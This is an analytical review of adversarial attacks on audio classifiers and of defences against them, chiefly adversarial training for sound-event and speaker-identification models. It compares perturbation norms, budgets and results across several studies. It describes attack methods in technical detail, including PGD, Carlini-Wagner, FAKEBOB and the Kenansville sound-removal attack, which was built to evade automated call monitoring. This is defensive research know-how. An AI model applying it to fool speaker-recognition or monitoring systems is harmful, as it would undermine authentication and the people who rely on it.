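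With the L2 norm of the change capped at 3, the six attacks fooled the adversarially trained models an average of 49.33% to 58.98% of the time, depending on the model. These rates differed by less than ten points, while the loss of clean accuracy varied more than fourfold. A developer choosing among these models would do well to pick one that loses little clean accuracy, since none of the others offers much more protection.

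The loudness of a change with an L2 norm of 3 is hard to judge. Spread evenly over a grid of 1,568 by 768 values, the change is about 0.0027 per value. How it would sound depends on how the software scales the spectrogram and on whether the altered grid corresponds to a sound at all.

Without a limit on the size of the change, the fooling rate could exceed 90%. This isn't a failure of the training, because an attacker allowed a large enough change can turn the spectrogram of a siren into that of a dog's bark, and the classifier should then change its answer.

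The training made attacks harder to hide but did not prevent them. The best evidence that it helped is that attackers then needed changes 1.372 to 2.892 times as large as for the undefended models. If the same ratios applied to noise in a waveform, the noise would have to be 2.7 to 9.2 dB louder. An attack that had been 40 dB quieter than the recording would then be 31 to 37 dB quieter, which is easier to notice but still faint.

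That is still a clearer gain than Kereliuk and colleagues found, although the two experiments used different networks, sounds and attacks. In particular, Alfonso Sallo and colleagues did not require the altered spectrograms to match real sounds.

### What the average hides

Alfonso Sallo and colleagues report only averages over all six test attacks, so their results are weak evidence about how the model fares against attacks absent from training. An average success rate of 50% could mean that every attack succeeded half the time, or that two attacks always succeeded and the other four succeeded a quarter of the time. In the second case, an attacker would use one of the two that always work, and the model would have no useful protection.

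Including black-box attacks makes the average harder to interpret. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019) found that only a small percentage of adversarial examples made against one sound classifier also fooled others. An attack that relies on this kind of transfer could have a low success rate even against an undefended model, and averaging it with stronger attacks would make a defence look better than it is.

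The averages also can't rule out catastrophic overfitting, the collapse that one-step training can cause. Separate results for each attack would show whether it occurred. The attacks needed large changes on average, so a complete collapse in all 48 models is unlikely, but individual models could have been much weaker against one attack than another.

The use of spectrograms adds a second uncertainty, since the reported fooling rates could be too high or too low for attacks with real sound. An attacker who must supply a sound file can make only some of the changes available to one who edits the spectrogram directly. Converting an altered spectrogram into sound may remove part of the change that fooled the classifier, which would make the reported rates too high. But a quiet change to the waveform may alter the spectrogram by more than an L2 norm of 3, the budget used in the test, and the test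 would then leave it out.

The combined input to ResNet-56 is further restricted because its wavelet and tonnetz parts come from the same recording, so a change to the sound will generally affect both. An attack that edits the grid freely can change the tonnetz part, which summarises the harmony, without changing the notes it summarises. Training on such mismatched inputs may teach the network to handle cases that never occur in real recordings.

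### Setting the budget by signal-to-noise ratio

Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Audio Classifiers*, reported a much better outcome, with adversarially trained models that resisted attacks without losing clean accuracy. The team changed both how it measured the budget and the attack it used in training.

They argue that SNR is a more natural measure for audio than a fixed norm, and show that any chosen SNR corresponds to an L2 limit. The link follows from the definition of SNR. The RMS of a signal is its L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of samples, and since the recording x and the change δ have the same number of samples, that factor cancels:

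‖δ‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ · 10^(−SNR/20)

A developer can therefore use an ordinary L2 attack and calculate a different limit for each clip. A four-second clip with 64,000 samples and an RMS of 0.063 has an L2 norm of about 16, so an SNR of 30 dB allows a change with a norm of about 0.5. For a clip ten times quieter, the same SNR allows only 0.05. If the limit stayed at 0.5, the quiet clip's SNR would be just 10 dB, and the noise would be easy to hear. Environmental recordings can differ this much in level, so a fixed limit may train a model on faint changes to some clips and obvious changes to others.

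For the training attack, Lu and colleagues used APGD, one of the components of AutoAttack. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes it as PGD with automatic step-size control, a check for steps that swing back and forth, and restarts. APGD is less likely than ordinary PGD to jump past a damaging change or stop short of it because of a badly chosen step size.

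Lu and colleagues also adapted CutMix, a technique from image training, by joining parts of two clips into a new one. Combined with adversarial training, it improved robustness on UrbanSound8K, one of the two datasets that Alfonso Sallo and colleagues had used. Mixed clips give the network more varied material, which may matter because these datasets are small. Dettmer and colleagues, for example, had only 1,200 ESC-50 clips for training after setting aside others for validation and testing.

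### Why one study lost accuracy and the other didn't

The stronger training attack probably does not explain the difference in clean accuracy. In the image experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, PGD-7 training lowered clean accuracy by 7.7 points, so a multi-step attack does not prevent the loss by itself. The stronger attack may still have avoided failures specific to FGSM, such as a collapse partway through training.

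A smaller budget is a more plausible reason. A network that trains on barely altered clips has less to adjust to, so it keeps more of its clean accuracy, but it learns to resist only small changes. Dettmer and colleagues saw this trade-off in their filter experiments on ESC-50 and two other datasets, where models trained with small budgets lost only a modest amount of clean accuracy. A claim that adversarial training doesn't affect clean accuracy is therefore most meaningful when the SNR is low enough for the attack to seriously harm an undefended model's performance.

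It may also matter whether the waveform or the spectrogram is changed. A limit based on SNR suits changes to the waveform, and any altered waveform is still a possible sound. If Lu and colleagues altered waveforms, their networks never trained on spectrograms that no sound could produce, while those of Alfonso Sallo and colleagues probably did.

The choice of network and input also matters, and is one reason the losses in the 2020 experiment ranged from 6.89 to 29.12. If these figures are in percentage points, the smallest loss is close to the loss from PGD-7 on images. The contrast between the two studies therefore comes partly from using the worst of the 48 models for the comparison.

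To separate these causes, researchers would need to train the same network on UrbanSound8K four times, once for each combination of attack (FGSM or APGD) and input (waveform or spectrogram). They would need to include the Griffin-Lim step in the spectrogram attacks so that every altered clip had a measurable SNR. They would also need to test all four models against the same attacks at the same SNR and report the results for each attack separately.

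## Speaker identification: training on one norm and testing on another

In the spectrogram experiments, some altered inputs did not correspond to any sound, and the averaged results hid how the models did against each attack. Jati and colleagues avoided both problems by altering waveforms and reporting results for each attack separately.

Their task was closed-set speaker identification, in which a model assigns each recording to one of a fixed list of 251 speakers. Random guessing would be right about 0.4% of the time. The 100 hours of speech came from LibriSpeech, a public collection of people reading English aloud. They trained on 90% of each speaker's recordings and tested on the other 10%. The L-infinity limit on perturbations was 0.002 in training and testing, except for one test attack that had no limit. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

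| Training | Clean | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | PGD-100 | Carlini-Wagner L2 (no limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94 | 25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| FGSM | 82 | 20 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Lipschitz regularisation | 96 | 44 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD-10 | 92 | 73 | 58 | 43 | 9 |

PGD-10 training was the only defence that worked at all against PGD-100, and it lowered clean accuracy by just two points. The PGD-trained model scored about 48% against PGD-10, 45% against PGD-20 and 43% against PGD-100. Its accuracy levelled off as the attacks used more steps, which suggests that ten steps were enough, or nearly enough, for training.

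FGSM training lowered clean accuracy by twelve points and gave almost no protection. It failed differently in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks...* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021), which used a task with 40 speakers. The model trained with FGSM at a budget of 0.01 identified 95.8% of FGSM examples of that size, but only 71.9% of clean recordings. A likely reason is label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, so a network can learn to infer the label from the change. Under a multi-step attack with the same budget, the model's accuracy was 30.6%.

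Lipschitz regularisation penalises a network for large changes in output when its input changes slightly. It gave the best clean accuracy and 44% accuracy against FGSM, but 0% against PGD-100, so testing with FGSM alone would have greatly overstated its robustness. Training on random noise reduced accuracy under FGSM to 17%, from 25% for the undefended model.

Even the PGD-trained model scored only 9% against the L2 attack. Jati and colleagues suggest that this is "probably" because they trained it in the L-infinity norm. The geometry of the two norms makes this explanation plausible, but the 9% score is poor evidence for it.

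### How far one norm covers another

For any change δ to a clip of n samples, the two norms obey

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

For a four-second clip of 64,000 samples, √n is about 253, so an L-infinity limit of 0.002 allows an L2 norm of up to 0.506. Changing a single sample by 0.01 gives an L2 norm about fifty times smaller but exceeds the L-infinity limit fivefold, so PGD training at 0.002 never includes such a change.

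If an attacker's L2 limit is 0.002 or less, every change they can make is within the training budget. If the limit is 0.506 or more, they can make every change the training budget allows and many others. Between these values, whether a change stays within the budget depends on how evenly the attacker spreads it. Random noise with an L2 norm of about 0.11 typically has a peak near 0.002, so evenly spread changes stay within the budget up to an L2 norm of about 0.11. Changes concentrated in a few samples can exceed the budget at much smaller L2 norms.

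The two norms also favour different changes. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the samples. For small changes, an attacker with an L-infinity budget ε does best by moving every sample by ε, which raises the loss by about ε · ‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. An attacker with an L2 budget r does best by changing each sample in proportion to its gradient, which raises the loss by about r · ‖g‖₂. Suppose both changes have the same L2 norm, so that r = ε√n. The L2 attacker's advantage is then

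√n · ‖g‖₂ / ‖g‖₁

This equals 1 if every sample has a gradient of the same size, and 10 if 1% of the samples have gradients of equal size and the rest have none. L-infinity training reduces the sum of the gradients' sizes but does not directly penalize concentrating them in a few samples. It still gives some protection against L2 attacks, because ‖g‖₂ cannot exceed ‖g‖₁.

### What an accuracy of 9% can show

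The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack searches for the change that minimises

‖δ‖₂ + c · h(x + δ)

The term h measures how far the correct speaker's score exceeds the highest wrong one, and it is zero once a wrong speaker scores higher. The weight c balances the attack's success against the size of the change to the audio. Joshi and colleagues describe a search that increases c after a failure and decreases it after a success to look for a smaller change.

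This procedure does not limit the size of the change, so low accuracy is expected, as with the practically unlimited attack on music classifiers. The remaining 9% may be recordings on which the search ran out of steps.

Accuracy under such an attack can therefore miss a real improvement. Suppose an attacker can fool an undefended model with a change 75 dB quieter than the speech, but needs one 45 dB quieter to fool a defended model. The defence has forced the attacker to make a change about thirty times larger in amplitude, but accuracy could be close to zero for both models.

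Jati and colleagues do not report how large a change was needed to fool the PGD-trained model, a figure that would show how much the training had helped. They give a mean SNR of about 75 dB for the L2 attack but do not say which model they attacked.

If it was the PGD-trained model, their explanation would be hard to defend. Changes that use the full L-infinity budget have an SNR of about 30 dB, so a change at 75 dB has an RMS about 178 times smaller. Over a four-second clip, this smaller change would have an L2 norm of about 0.0028 and could move at most two of the 64,000 samples by more than 0.002, so nearly all of it would lie within the range that training had covered.

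The 75 dB more likely comes from the undefended model. The PGD-trained model correctly identified 43% of recordings under PGD-100 but only 9% under the L2 attack, so it identified at least 34% of the recordings under the first attack but not the second. If the L2 changes to those recordings were as small as 75 dB implies, PGD-100 failed to find far smaller changes that would have worked and were almost entirely within its budget. Gradient masking can cause such failures, but the results stayed steady as PGD steps increased, which gives no sign of it.

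To test the norm explanation, the researchers would need to sort the successful L2 changes by size and by the largest change to any one sample. The possible results for a four-second clip are as follows.

| Successful change against the PGD-trained model | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| No sample moves by more than 0.002 | The model failed on a change that its training allowed |
| Some samples move by more than 0.002, and the L2 norm is below 0.506 | The model was weak against changes that the L-infinity budget excluded |
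| The L2 norm is above 0.506 | The attacker needed a larger change than any allowed in training |

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) handled the same problem on images by discarding any change larger than a chosen limit, so an attack that must exceed the limit to fool the model counts as a failure. One run of the attack is enough to estimate accuracy at every L2 limit, because the researchers can take the smallest successful change it finds for each recording and count how many of these changes exceed the limit.

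Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that the size of the perturbation budget used in training matters as well as its norm. They trained speaker models with PGD-10 at several L-infinity budgets and tested them with the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack.

| L-infinity budget in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Carlini-Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| 0.0001 | 98.8% | 1.4% |
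| 0.001 | 97.2% | 4.4% |
| 0.01 | 70.9% | 32.5% |
| Random, from 0 to 0.01 | 75.5% | 30.3% |

The larger L-infinity budget helped enough to suggest that the wrong norm was not the whole problem. But it also lowered clean accuracy by 25 to 29 points, which Joshi and colleagues call unacceptable. They also ran only ten gradient steps for each value of c and do not report the size of the changes, so part of the 32.5% could come from an attack that stopped too early.

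High accuracy under this attack can be misleading too. Joshi and colleagues added loud random noise to each recording before classifying it with a network trained to handle such noise. Accuracy under the L2 attack was 96.9%, three times the best result from PGD training. But the attack looks for the smallest change that works, and they set its confidence margin to zero, so a wrong speaker only has to score slightly higher than the right one. The random noise can easily reverse such a small difference. An attacker who expected the noise could set a wider margin and accept a larger change to the recording.

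### Longer training on the same speakers

In *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020) again used the same 251 speakers, type of network and budget of 0.002. They trained for 200 epochs instead of 30, with a different optimiser and a learning rate that fell in stages. All the attacks in the table use the L-infinity norm, and the number after an attack's name is its number of steps.

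| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-40 | Carlini-Wagner-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.55% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM | 97.64% | 14.86% | 9.59% | 12.37% |
| Feature scattering | 96.12% | 60.69% | 53.19% | 32.54% |
| PGD-10 | 97.30% | 78.22% | 75.55% | 75.34% |
| Hybrid | 97.68% | 81.12% | 78.84% | 78.52% |

The hybrid method still alters recordings in ten steps, but each step raises the sum of three losses. The first is the ordinary classification loss. The second, the margin loss, comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack and compares the correct speaker's score with the highest wrong one. The third, the feature scattering loss, ignores the labels and measures how far the network's outputs for a whole batch of altered recordings are from its outputs for the originals. The network then trains on the original and altered recordings with the ordinary classification loss.

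Training on the hybrid attack improved accuracy under PGD-40 by 3.29 points over plain PGD-10 training. Pal and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. The difference between the two papers' results is about ten times larger. Plain PGD-10 training reached 75.55% in Pal and colleagues' experiment, compared with 43% to 45% in the earlier experiment under attacks of 20 to 100 steps.

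Much of that difference probably comes from better training in general, since the undefended model also improved, from 94% to 99.55%. The new schedule processed 200 × 90 = 18,000 hours of audio, nearly seven times as much as before. The optimiser changed too, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the extra epochs. Either way, PGD-10 training could take this network beyond 43%.

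The 40-step tests that Pal and colleagues call "strong unseen attacks" have the same norm and limit as the training attack and mostly just take more steps. The Carlini-Wagner version is even less new to the hybrid model, which had trained on a margin loss of the same kind. But a different loss can matter when training uses only one. The model trained with feature scattering alone scored 96.47% against 40 steps of feature scattering and 32.54% against 40 steps of Carlini-Wagner under the same limit.

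The checks for gradient masking were reassuring. Examples made against the undefended model hardly affected the PGD-trained one, which still scored 97.30%, so white-box attacks were stronger, as expected without gradient masking. Accuracy also approached zero when the budget was large enough. But the paper left L1 and L2 attacks to future work, so it is unknown whether fooling the better-trained model would have taken a larger L2 change.

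### Training against several norms

Adding a second norm to training may not make a model robust in both norms. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for some data, no model can be robust to perturbations in both the L-infinity norm and the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes.

Their example has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input contains one strong number, which usually equals the label, and many weak numbers, whose means have the same sign as the label but are close to zero. Suppose there are 10,000 weak numbers, each with a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak number barely helps to predict the class, but the average of all 10,000 has the correct sign 97.7% of the time.

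An L-infinity attacker can shift every weak number by 0.04, which reverses the evidence from all of them and leaves the strong number unchanged. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong number and leave the weak ones unchanged. The strong number therefore points to +1 and the weak ones to −1 both for an input of class +1 after the L-infinity attack and for an input of class −1 after the L1 attack. Because these two kinds of input have exactly the same distribution but different correct labels, a classifier can gain accuracy on one only by losing it on the other. Its accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%, so their average is no better than guessing.

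The result does not settle the question for speaker identification. Tramèr and Boneh extend the proof to other pairs of norms, but not to L-infinity with L2. They also note that such artificial distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

The conflict between norms was much milder on CIFAR-10 photographs. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training on both norms. One makes an example in each norm and trains only on the more damaging one, while the other trains on both examples. In the last column, the attacker chooses the more effective norm for each image.

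| Training | L-infinity attack | L1 attack | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| More damaging example | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |
| Both examples | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |

Adding L1 attacks to training raised accuracy against them from 16.4% to 62.5%, but lowered accuracy against L-infinity attacks by about five points. That is a good trade for anyone who expects both kinds of attack. If defending against one norm did not conflict with defending against the other, the best possible result in the last column would have been 66.2%.

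The result was worse on handwritten digits, where a model trained against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks reached only 52.4% accuracy when the attacker could choose among them, partly because of gradient masking. The masking was clearest in a model trained on L-infinity alone, which scored 78.1% against PGD in the L2 norm but 14.0% against an L2 attack that does not follow gradients. Its first layer ignored pixel values below a threshold of 0.3. Most pixels in these images are zero, so the gradient did not show that a few large changes could cross the threshold. Speech rarely consists mostly of exact zeros, but the result is a reason not to rely on gradient attacks alone when testing a new norm.

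Each added norm increases the computation needed for training. With PGD-10 in both the L-infinity and L2 norms, making the examples takes 20 pairs of forward and backward passes and the update takes at least one more, compared with 11 pairs in total for a single norm. Some norms also need more steps. Tramèr and Boneh used 20 for L1 on photographs because the attack was too weak with ten.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) combined the norms in a single attack. Each step of the attack finds the steepest direction for each norm and takes the most damaging one. On CIFAR-10, training with this attack gave 47.0% accuracy against an attacker who could choose among L-infinity, L2 and L1, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods. This is lower than Tramèr and Boneh's 61.1% partly because the test added a third norm and allowed larger perturbations, including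 an L-infinity limit nearly twice as large.

An attacker can also mix two kinds of change in one input. Tramèr and Boneh found that mixing L-infinity and L1 noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing L-infinity noise with small rotations and shifts lowered it more, from 65.7% to 56.0%, even though each part used only a share of its usual budget. For audio, this suggests that testing noise and filtering separately could overstate a model's robustness to both together.

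### Blind spots in the training data

A model can also fail against attacks within the norm and budget it was trained on if a recording differs too much from the training recordings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* that adversarial training mainly protects inputs close to the training examples. They used a neural network's internal features to measure how far each test image was from its nearest training images, and found that robustness declined with distance.

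Their attack exploits this in two stages. It first changes the contrast or brightness of an image slightly, replacing each pixel x with αx + β, where α is close to 1 and β close to 0. The model still classifies this image correctly. The attack then searches for a small adversarial change to the new image, and often succeeds where the same search on the original image would have failed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two changes together exceed what adversarial training is meant to withstand.

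The threshold that Tramèr and Boneh found is another possible explanation for the results on digits. Both papers examined the digit model by Mądry and colleagues, which relies on background pixels staying below 0.3. Making the background slightly grey brings those pixels closer to the threshold, so a smaller change can cross it. The results would then reflect a weakness of this one network rather than a general effect of distance. However, Zhang and colleagues saw similar results with models trained by two other methods, so the threshold may not explain everything.

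They also estimate that about half of the CIFAR-10 test images are already in blind spots. Ordinary PGD fools the model on a similar share of images, so calling an image a blind spot adds little unless its distance from the training data predicts whether the model fails on it. Their measurements do show such a trend. Tramèr and Boneh's models reached 100% accuracy in training but about 60% under attack on new images, which is also consistent with protection being limited to inputs near the training data.

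For a waveform, the factor α is the volume. Halving it also halves the recording's RMS, so a fixed budget of 0.002 gives an SNR of 24 dB instead of 30 dB. A speaker model could then lose accuracy because the noise is louder relative to the recording, even if the model has no blind spot. A fair test would halve the budget as well. If accuracy still fell, training at random volumes would be a remedy that adds no attack steps. Zhang and colleagues accept that varying the training data can remove some blind spots, but argue that no practical amount of data can cover them all when inputs have so many dimensions.

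## Speaker recognition: an attack that removes sound instead of adding noise

The attacks on speaker models described so far all add something to the recording, but an attacker can also remove sound. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, distinguish optimisation-based attacks, such as PGD, from attacks based on signal processing. They also grade defences by how many kinds of attack they resist, because a designer usually can't know which kind an attacker will choose.

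Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, tested a PGD-trained speaker model against nine attacks, including one that removes sound. As in Jati and colleagues' work, the model had to identify which of 251 LibriSpeech readers was speaking. They trained AudioNet, a small convolutional network, for 300 epochs with PGD-10 and tested it on 2,887 recordings averaging 11.7 seconds. The L-infinity attacks had a budget of 0.002. Chen and colleagues saved every adversarial example as a 16-bit audio file before testing it, because rounding can undo very small changes. They released their code as a testing platform called SpeakerGuard.

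| Test | What the attacker has | Limit on the change | Ordinary training | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recordings | – | – | 99.06% | 95.67% |
| FGSM | Weights | 0.002 per sample | 19.61% | 75.20% |
| PGD-10 | Weights | 0.002 per sample | 0% | 58.19% |
| PGD-100 | Weights | 0.002 per sample | 0% | 53.83% |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity, 10 steps | Weights | 0.002 per sample | 0% | 58.95% |
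| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity, 100 steps | Weights | 0.002 per sample | 0% | 55.56% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | Weights | None | 0% | 0% |
| FAKEBOB | Outputs only | 0.002 per sample | 0.35% | 85.63% |
| SirenAttack | Outputs only | 0.002 per sample | 0.38% | 86.73% |
| Kenansville | Outputs only | No norm limit | 0.03% | 0.03% |

FAKEBOB estimates the gradient from the model's scores on many noisy copies of a recording. SirenAttack moves a swarm of candidate changes towards the best-scoring ones, without using a gradient. The model had not trained on either attack, but it resisted both better than it resisted PGD. Both attacks keep every sample within 0.002 of its original value, so they search among the same changes as PGD, but with less information. For this model, the changes an attack could make mattered more than how it searched for them.

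Chen and colleagues report that the L2 attack fooled the PGD-trained model on every recording, much as it had in Jati and colleagues' experiment. PGD training still made the attack harder, which the 0% accuracy doesn't show. The mean SNR fell from 55.87 dB against the ordinary model to 36.96 dB against the PGD-trained one, so the attacker needed a change about nine times larger in amplitude.

These sizes also give some support to Jati and colleagues' view that the L2 attack worked because training had used the L-infinity norm. On another model, PGD examples within the 0.002 budget had an SNR of about 31 dB. The L2 attack therefore seems to have succeeded with quieter changes than training allowed, presumably by concentrating them in certain samples and changing those by more than 0.002.

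Chen and colleagues' training run covered about 26,000 hours of audio, more than Pal and colleagues' run. Yet the resulting model was over 20 points less accurate under PGD-100 than Pal and colleagues' PGD-trained model was under PGD-40. Extra epochs alone therefore probably don't explain the gap. Pal and colleagues' optimiser and falling learning rate are more likely causes.

### Why PGD training did not help

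Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) designed the Kenansville attack to help people evade automated monitoring of phone calls, and described it in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*. The attack splits a recording into components, discards weak ones and rebuilds the sound from the rest. The researchers suspected that speech models depend on faint parts of speech that listeners don't need. The name comes from a speech recogniser that transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

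The 0.03% in the table is one recording out of 2,887 for both models. Chen and colleagues explain this by noting that PGD is an optimisation-based attack, while Kenansville is a signal-processing one. A more concrete reason is the size of the change. On another, undefended model, they measured a mean SNR of 8.73 dB for Kenansville and 31.29 dB for PGD-100, so the sound Kenansville removes is about 13 times larger in amplitude than the noise PGD adds.

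For speech with an RMS of 0.063, as in the earlier example, an SNR of 8.73 dB means removing sound with an RMS of about 0.023. Training with a budget of 0.002 would have turned the same components down by less than a tenth of that amount and never removed them entirely.

However, as with the L2 attack, accuracy is a poor measure of what training achieved, because Kenansville has no fixed budget. It searches for the smallest removal that produces an error, and it can remove a great deal. PGD training might have forced the attacker to remove more sound without changing the final accuracy. Chen and colleagues report SNRs for the L2 attack on the trained model but not for Kenansville, so their result shows that Kenansville still works, but not whether it became harder to hide.

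It is also unclear how serious these errors are. In Abdullah and colleagues' listening test, people transcribed 98% of unaltered clips correctly and 90% of altered ones. The researchers call this difference insignificant because its p-value of 0.024 was above their chosen threshold of 0.01, although it would be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. The test measured whether people could understand the words, not whether they could recognise the speaker. If the attack also removes what people use to tell voices apart, a listener would fail to recognise the speaker too.

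The distortion was probably audible in Chen and colleagues' experiment. They measured speech quality with PESQ, a standard estimate of how listeners would rate it, which runs from −0.5 (worst) to 4.5 (best). Kenansville examples averaged 1.87, compared with 2.70 for PGD-100 examples.

### Adding the missing attack to training

Chen and colleagues tried adding Kenansville examples to training, a commonly proposed fix when a model fails against an attack it wasn't trained on. They report that this did not make the model more robust to Kenansville and that it significantly lowered clean accuracy. They give no figures and do not describe how they mixed the new examples into training.

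They suggest a different cause for each result. The lack of robustness may come from weak examples. Kenansville searches for the smallest amount of sound it can remove to cause an error, so its examples are only just misclassified, far from the worst case that adversarial training needs. On the undefended model, the mean loss was 3.32 for Kenansville examples and 67.10 for PGD-100 examples. FGSM examples had a similar loss to Kenansville's, 3.91, and training on FGSM had given Jati and colleagues' model almost no protection against stronger attacks.

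The large distortion may cause the loss of clean accuracy. A network trained on speech that is missing many of its details has to rely less on them, even though those details help identify speakers in ordinary recordings.

Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish between them. Chen and colleagues report one attempt and did not vary the strength of the examples independently of their distortion. Varying them independently is difficult with this attack, since the simplest way to raise the loss is to remove more sound.

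One useful training run would use PGD examples from an attack that stops at the first wrong answer, so the examples would be weak but quiet. If the model still became robust to PGD, weak examples could not be the whole problem. Another useful run would remove the same amount of sound at random. If clean accuracy fell just as far, distortion alone could explain the loss.

A third possible explanation is how Chen and colleagues measured the result. If they tested the new model's accuracy under the same attack, with no limit on how much sound the attack could remove, accuracy could have stayed near zero even if training had helped.

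Abdullah and colleagues' own experiment suggests this is possible. They trained keyword recognisers on ten words, altering the training recordings by a different fixed amount for each model, then measured how much distortion the attack needed to fool them. Training on altered recordings made the models less sensitive to the attack. But accuracy on clean recordings fell from 85% with ordinary training to 78.6% with the lightest alteration and 37.8% with the heaviest.

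Abdullah and colleagues warn against treating this as strong evidence for a defence. They tested only 20 recordings per keyword and counted an attack as failed once its distortion passed a conservative limit for human comprehension, even though people might still understand some recordings beyond it. The training also differed from adversarial training as defined here, because it altered recordings by preset amounts instead of searching for the removal that would most harm the network at that point in training.

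That difference may matter. In *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026), a standard detector had an EER of 37.2% under a filter attack on real-world recordings. Training on random filters lowered it only to 36.7%, while training on filters chosen to do the most damage lowered it to 27.8%. Adding the missing attack can therefore help when the training examples are strong enough. Chen and colleagues' failure suggests it may not always work, but one attempt reported without figures is weak evidence that it can't work for removed sound.

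They suggest trying Lipschitz regularisation next. This is not very promising, because the method deals with small changes to the input and had already failed against PGD-100 in Jati and colleagues' experiment.

### Combining adversarial training with feature compression

Chen and colleagues had more success by changing both the network's input and its training. Their model converts each recording into a sequence of short frames, each described by a list of numbers. Their method, feature compression, uses k-means clustering to group similar frames and replaces each group with its average. Their chosen setting produces one average for every five frames, so a 12-second recording shrinks from about 1,200 frames to about 240.

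Averaging weakens changes that differ from frame to frame. K-means also starts from randomly chosen frames, so the same recording can produce different groups each time.

The randomness makes the defence harder to test. An attacker who computes one gradient learns how to fool the model for one grouping, but the model will use another when it receives the altered file. Gradients for different groupings can also conflict. The attack may then fail even though there is a change that works for most groupings, and the model will look more robust than it is.

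The remedy is expectation over transformation, which here averages the gradient over R random draws of the grouping instead of R simulated rooms. The random error in that average is proportional to 1/√R, so 275 draws reduce it about 17-fold. Chen and colleagues increased R until accuracy stopped falling, which took about 50 draws for a defence that added random noise to the recording and 275 for feature compression.

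They criticise Joshi and colleagues for testing their defence without properly accounting for its random noise. This is another reason to distrust the 96.9% accuracy reported for the defence under the L2 attack.

The attack settings had a large effect on the results. With 50 draws and a step of ε/5, the combined defence scored 85.50% under PGD-100, over 30 points more than PGD training alone. Chen and colleagues then tuned the number of draws and the step size on 1,000 of the test recordings.

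| Defence | Draws per step | Steps | Step size | Passes per attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training alone | 1 | 100 | ε/40 | 100 | 47.0% |
| PGD training with feature compression | 275 | 100 | ε/20 | 27,500 | 60.62% |

The advantage shrank to 13.62 points, still far more than chance would produce with 1,000 recordings. PGD training alone also looked worse than before because the attack with the smaller step was more effective.

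The 27,500 passes, which Chen and colleagues count as queries to the model, matter less than they suggest, because an attacker with the weights can run the passes on their own computer. If each took 10 milliseconds, the attack would last under five minutes instead of one second. The extra computation is more of a problem for the developer, who also has to average gradients during training. Chen and colleagues used ten draws per step, which by the count given earlier takes at least nine times as many passes as PGD-10 training alone.

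The L2 attack provides better evidence for the combination. It succeeded nearly every time once the attacker required a wide margin between the wrong speaker's score and the right one's, but the SNR fell to 15.61 dB. The change to the audio was about twelve times larger in amplitude than the attack needed against PGD training alone. Quieter changes might work with more averaging.

Clean accuracy also rose, from 95.67% with PGD training alone to 97.81%. Chen and colleagues think the random grouping acts like extra training data. By contrast, smoothing the waveform (by either of two methods) or reducing its sampling rate lowered the PGD-trained model's accuracy under PGD-100.

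Under Kenansville, the combined model scored 39.94%. Adding random noise to the recording instead gave nearly the same score, 39.80%, even though that defence did much worse against PGD. This suggests the improvement comes from randomness rather than an ability to cope with missing sound. Chen and colleagues say that random answers disrupt the attack's search for the right amount to remove. An attack that repeated each query and took the majority answer might do considerably better.

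### Digital files, and the studies since

Chen and colleagues sent all their attacks directly to the model as digital files. They argue that digital attacks are the harder test because playback weakens an attack by distorting it. For example, one attack described in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) succeeded 98% of the time as a file but only 50% of the time when played through the air.

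This argument is weaker for Kenansville, because phone networks already remove some of the sound in speech. Abdullah and colleagues sent altered recordings over a mobile network, and many still fooled speech recognisers. They expected the same for speaker recognition but did not test it.

No speaker-recognition study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested an adversarially trained model against an attack that removes sound. The 2025 survey still relies on Jati and colleagues' experiment for its view that PGD training is the most effective defence. *NCCR* (2025) reuses SpeakerGuard, AudioNet and the 251 speakers, but it uses them to measure robustness and detect adversarial examples. Its attacks include PGD, Carlini-Wagner L2 and FAKEBOB, which all add a small perturbation to the audio.

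Other recent work tries to clean the recording before it reaches the speaker model. *Positive-incentive noise predictor for adversarial purification in speaker verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to add noise that counteracts an attack. *MDD* rebuilds the speech from a partly masked spectrogram and a transcript. It needs no adversarial examples for training, so there is no training attack to choose. Because it restores missing parts of speech, it would be worth testing against an attack that removes them.

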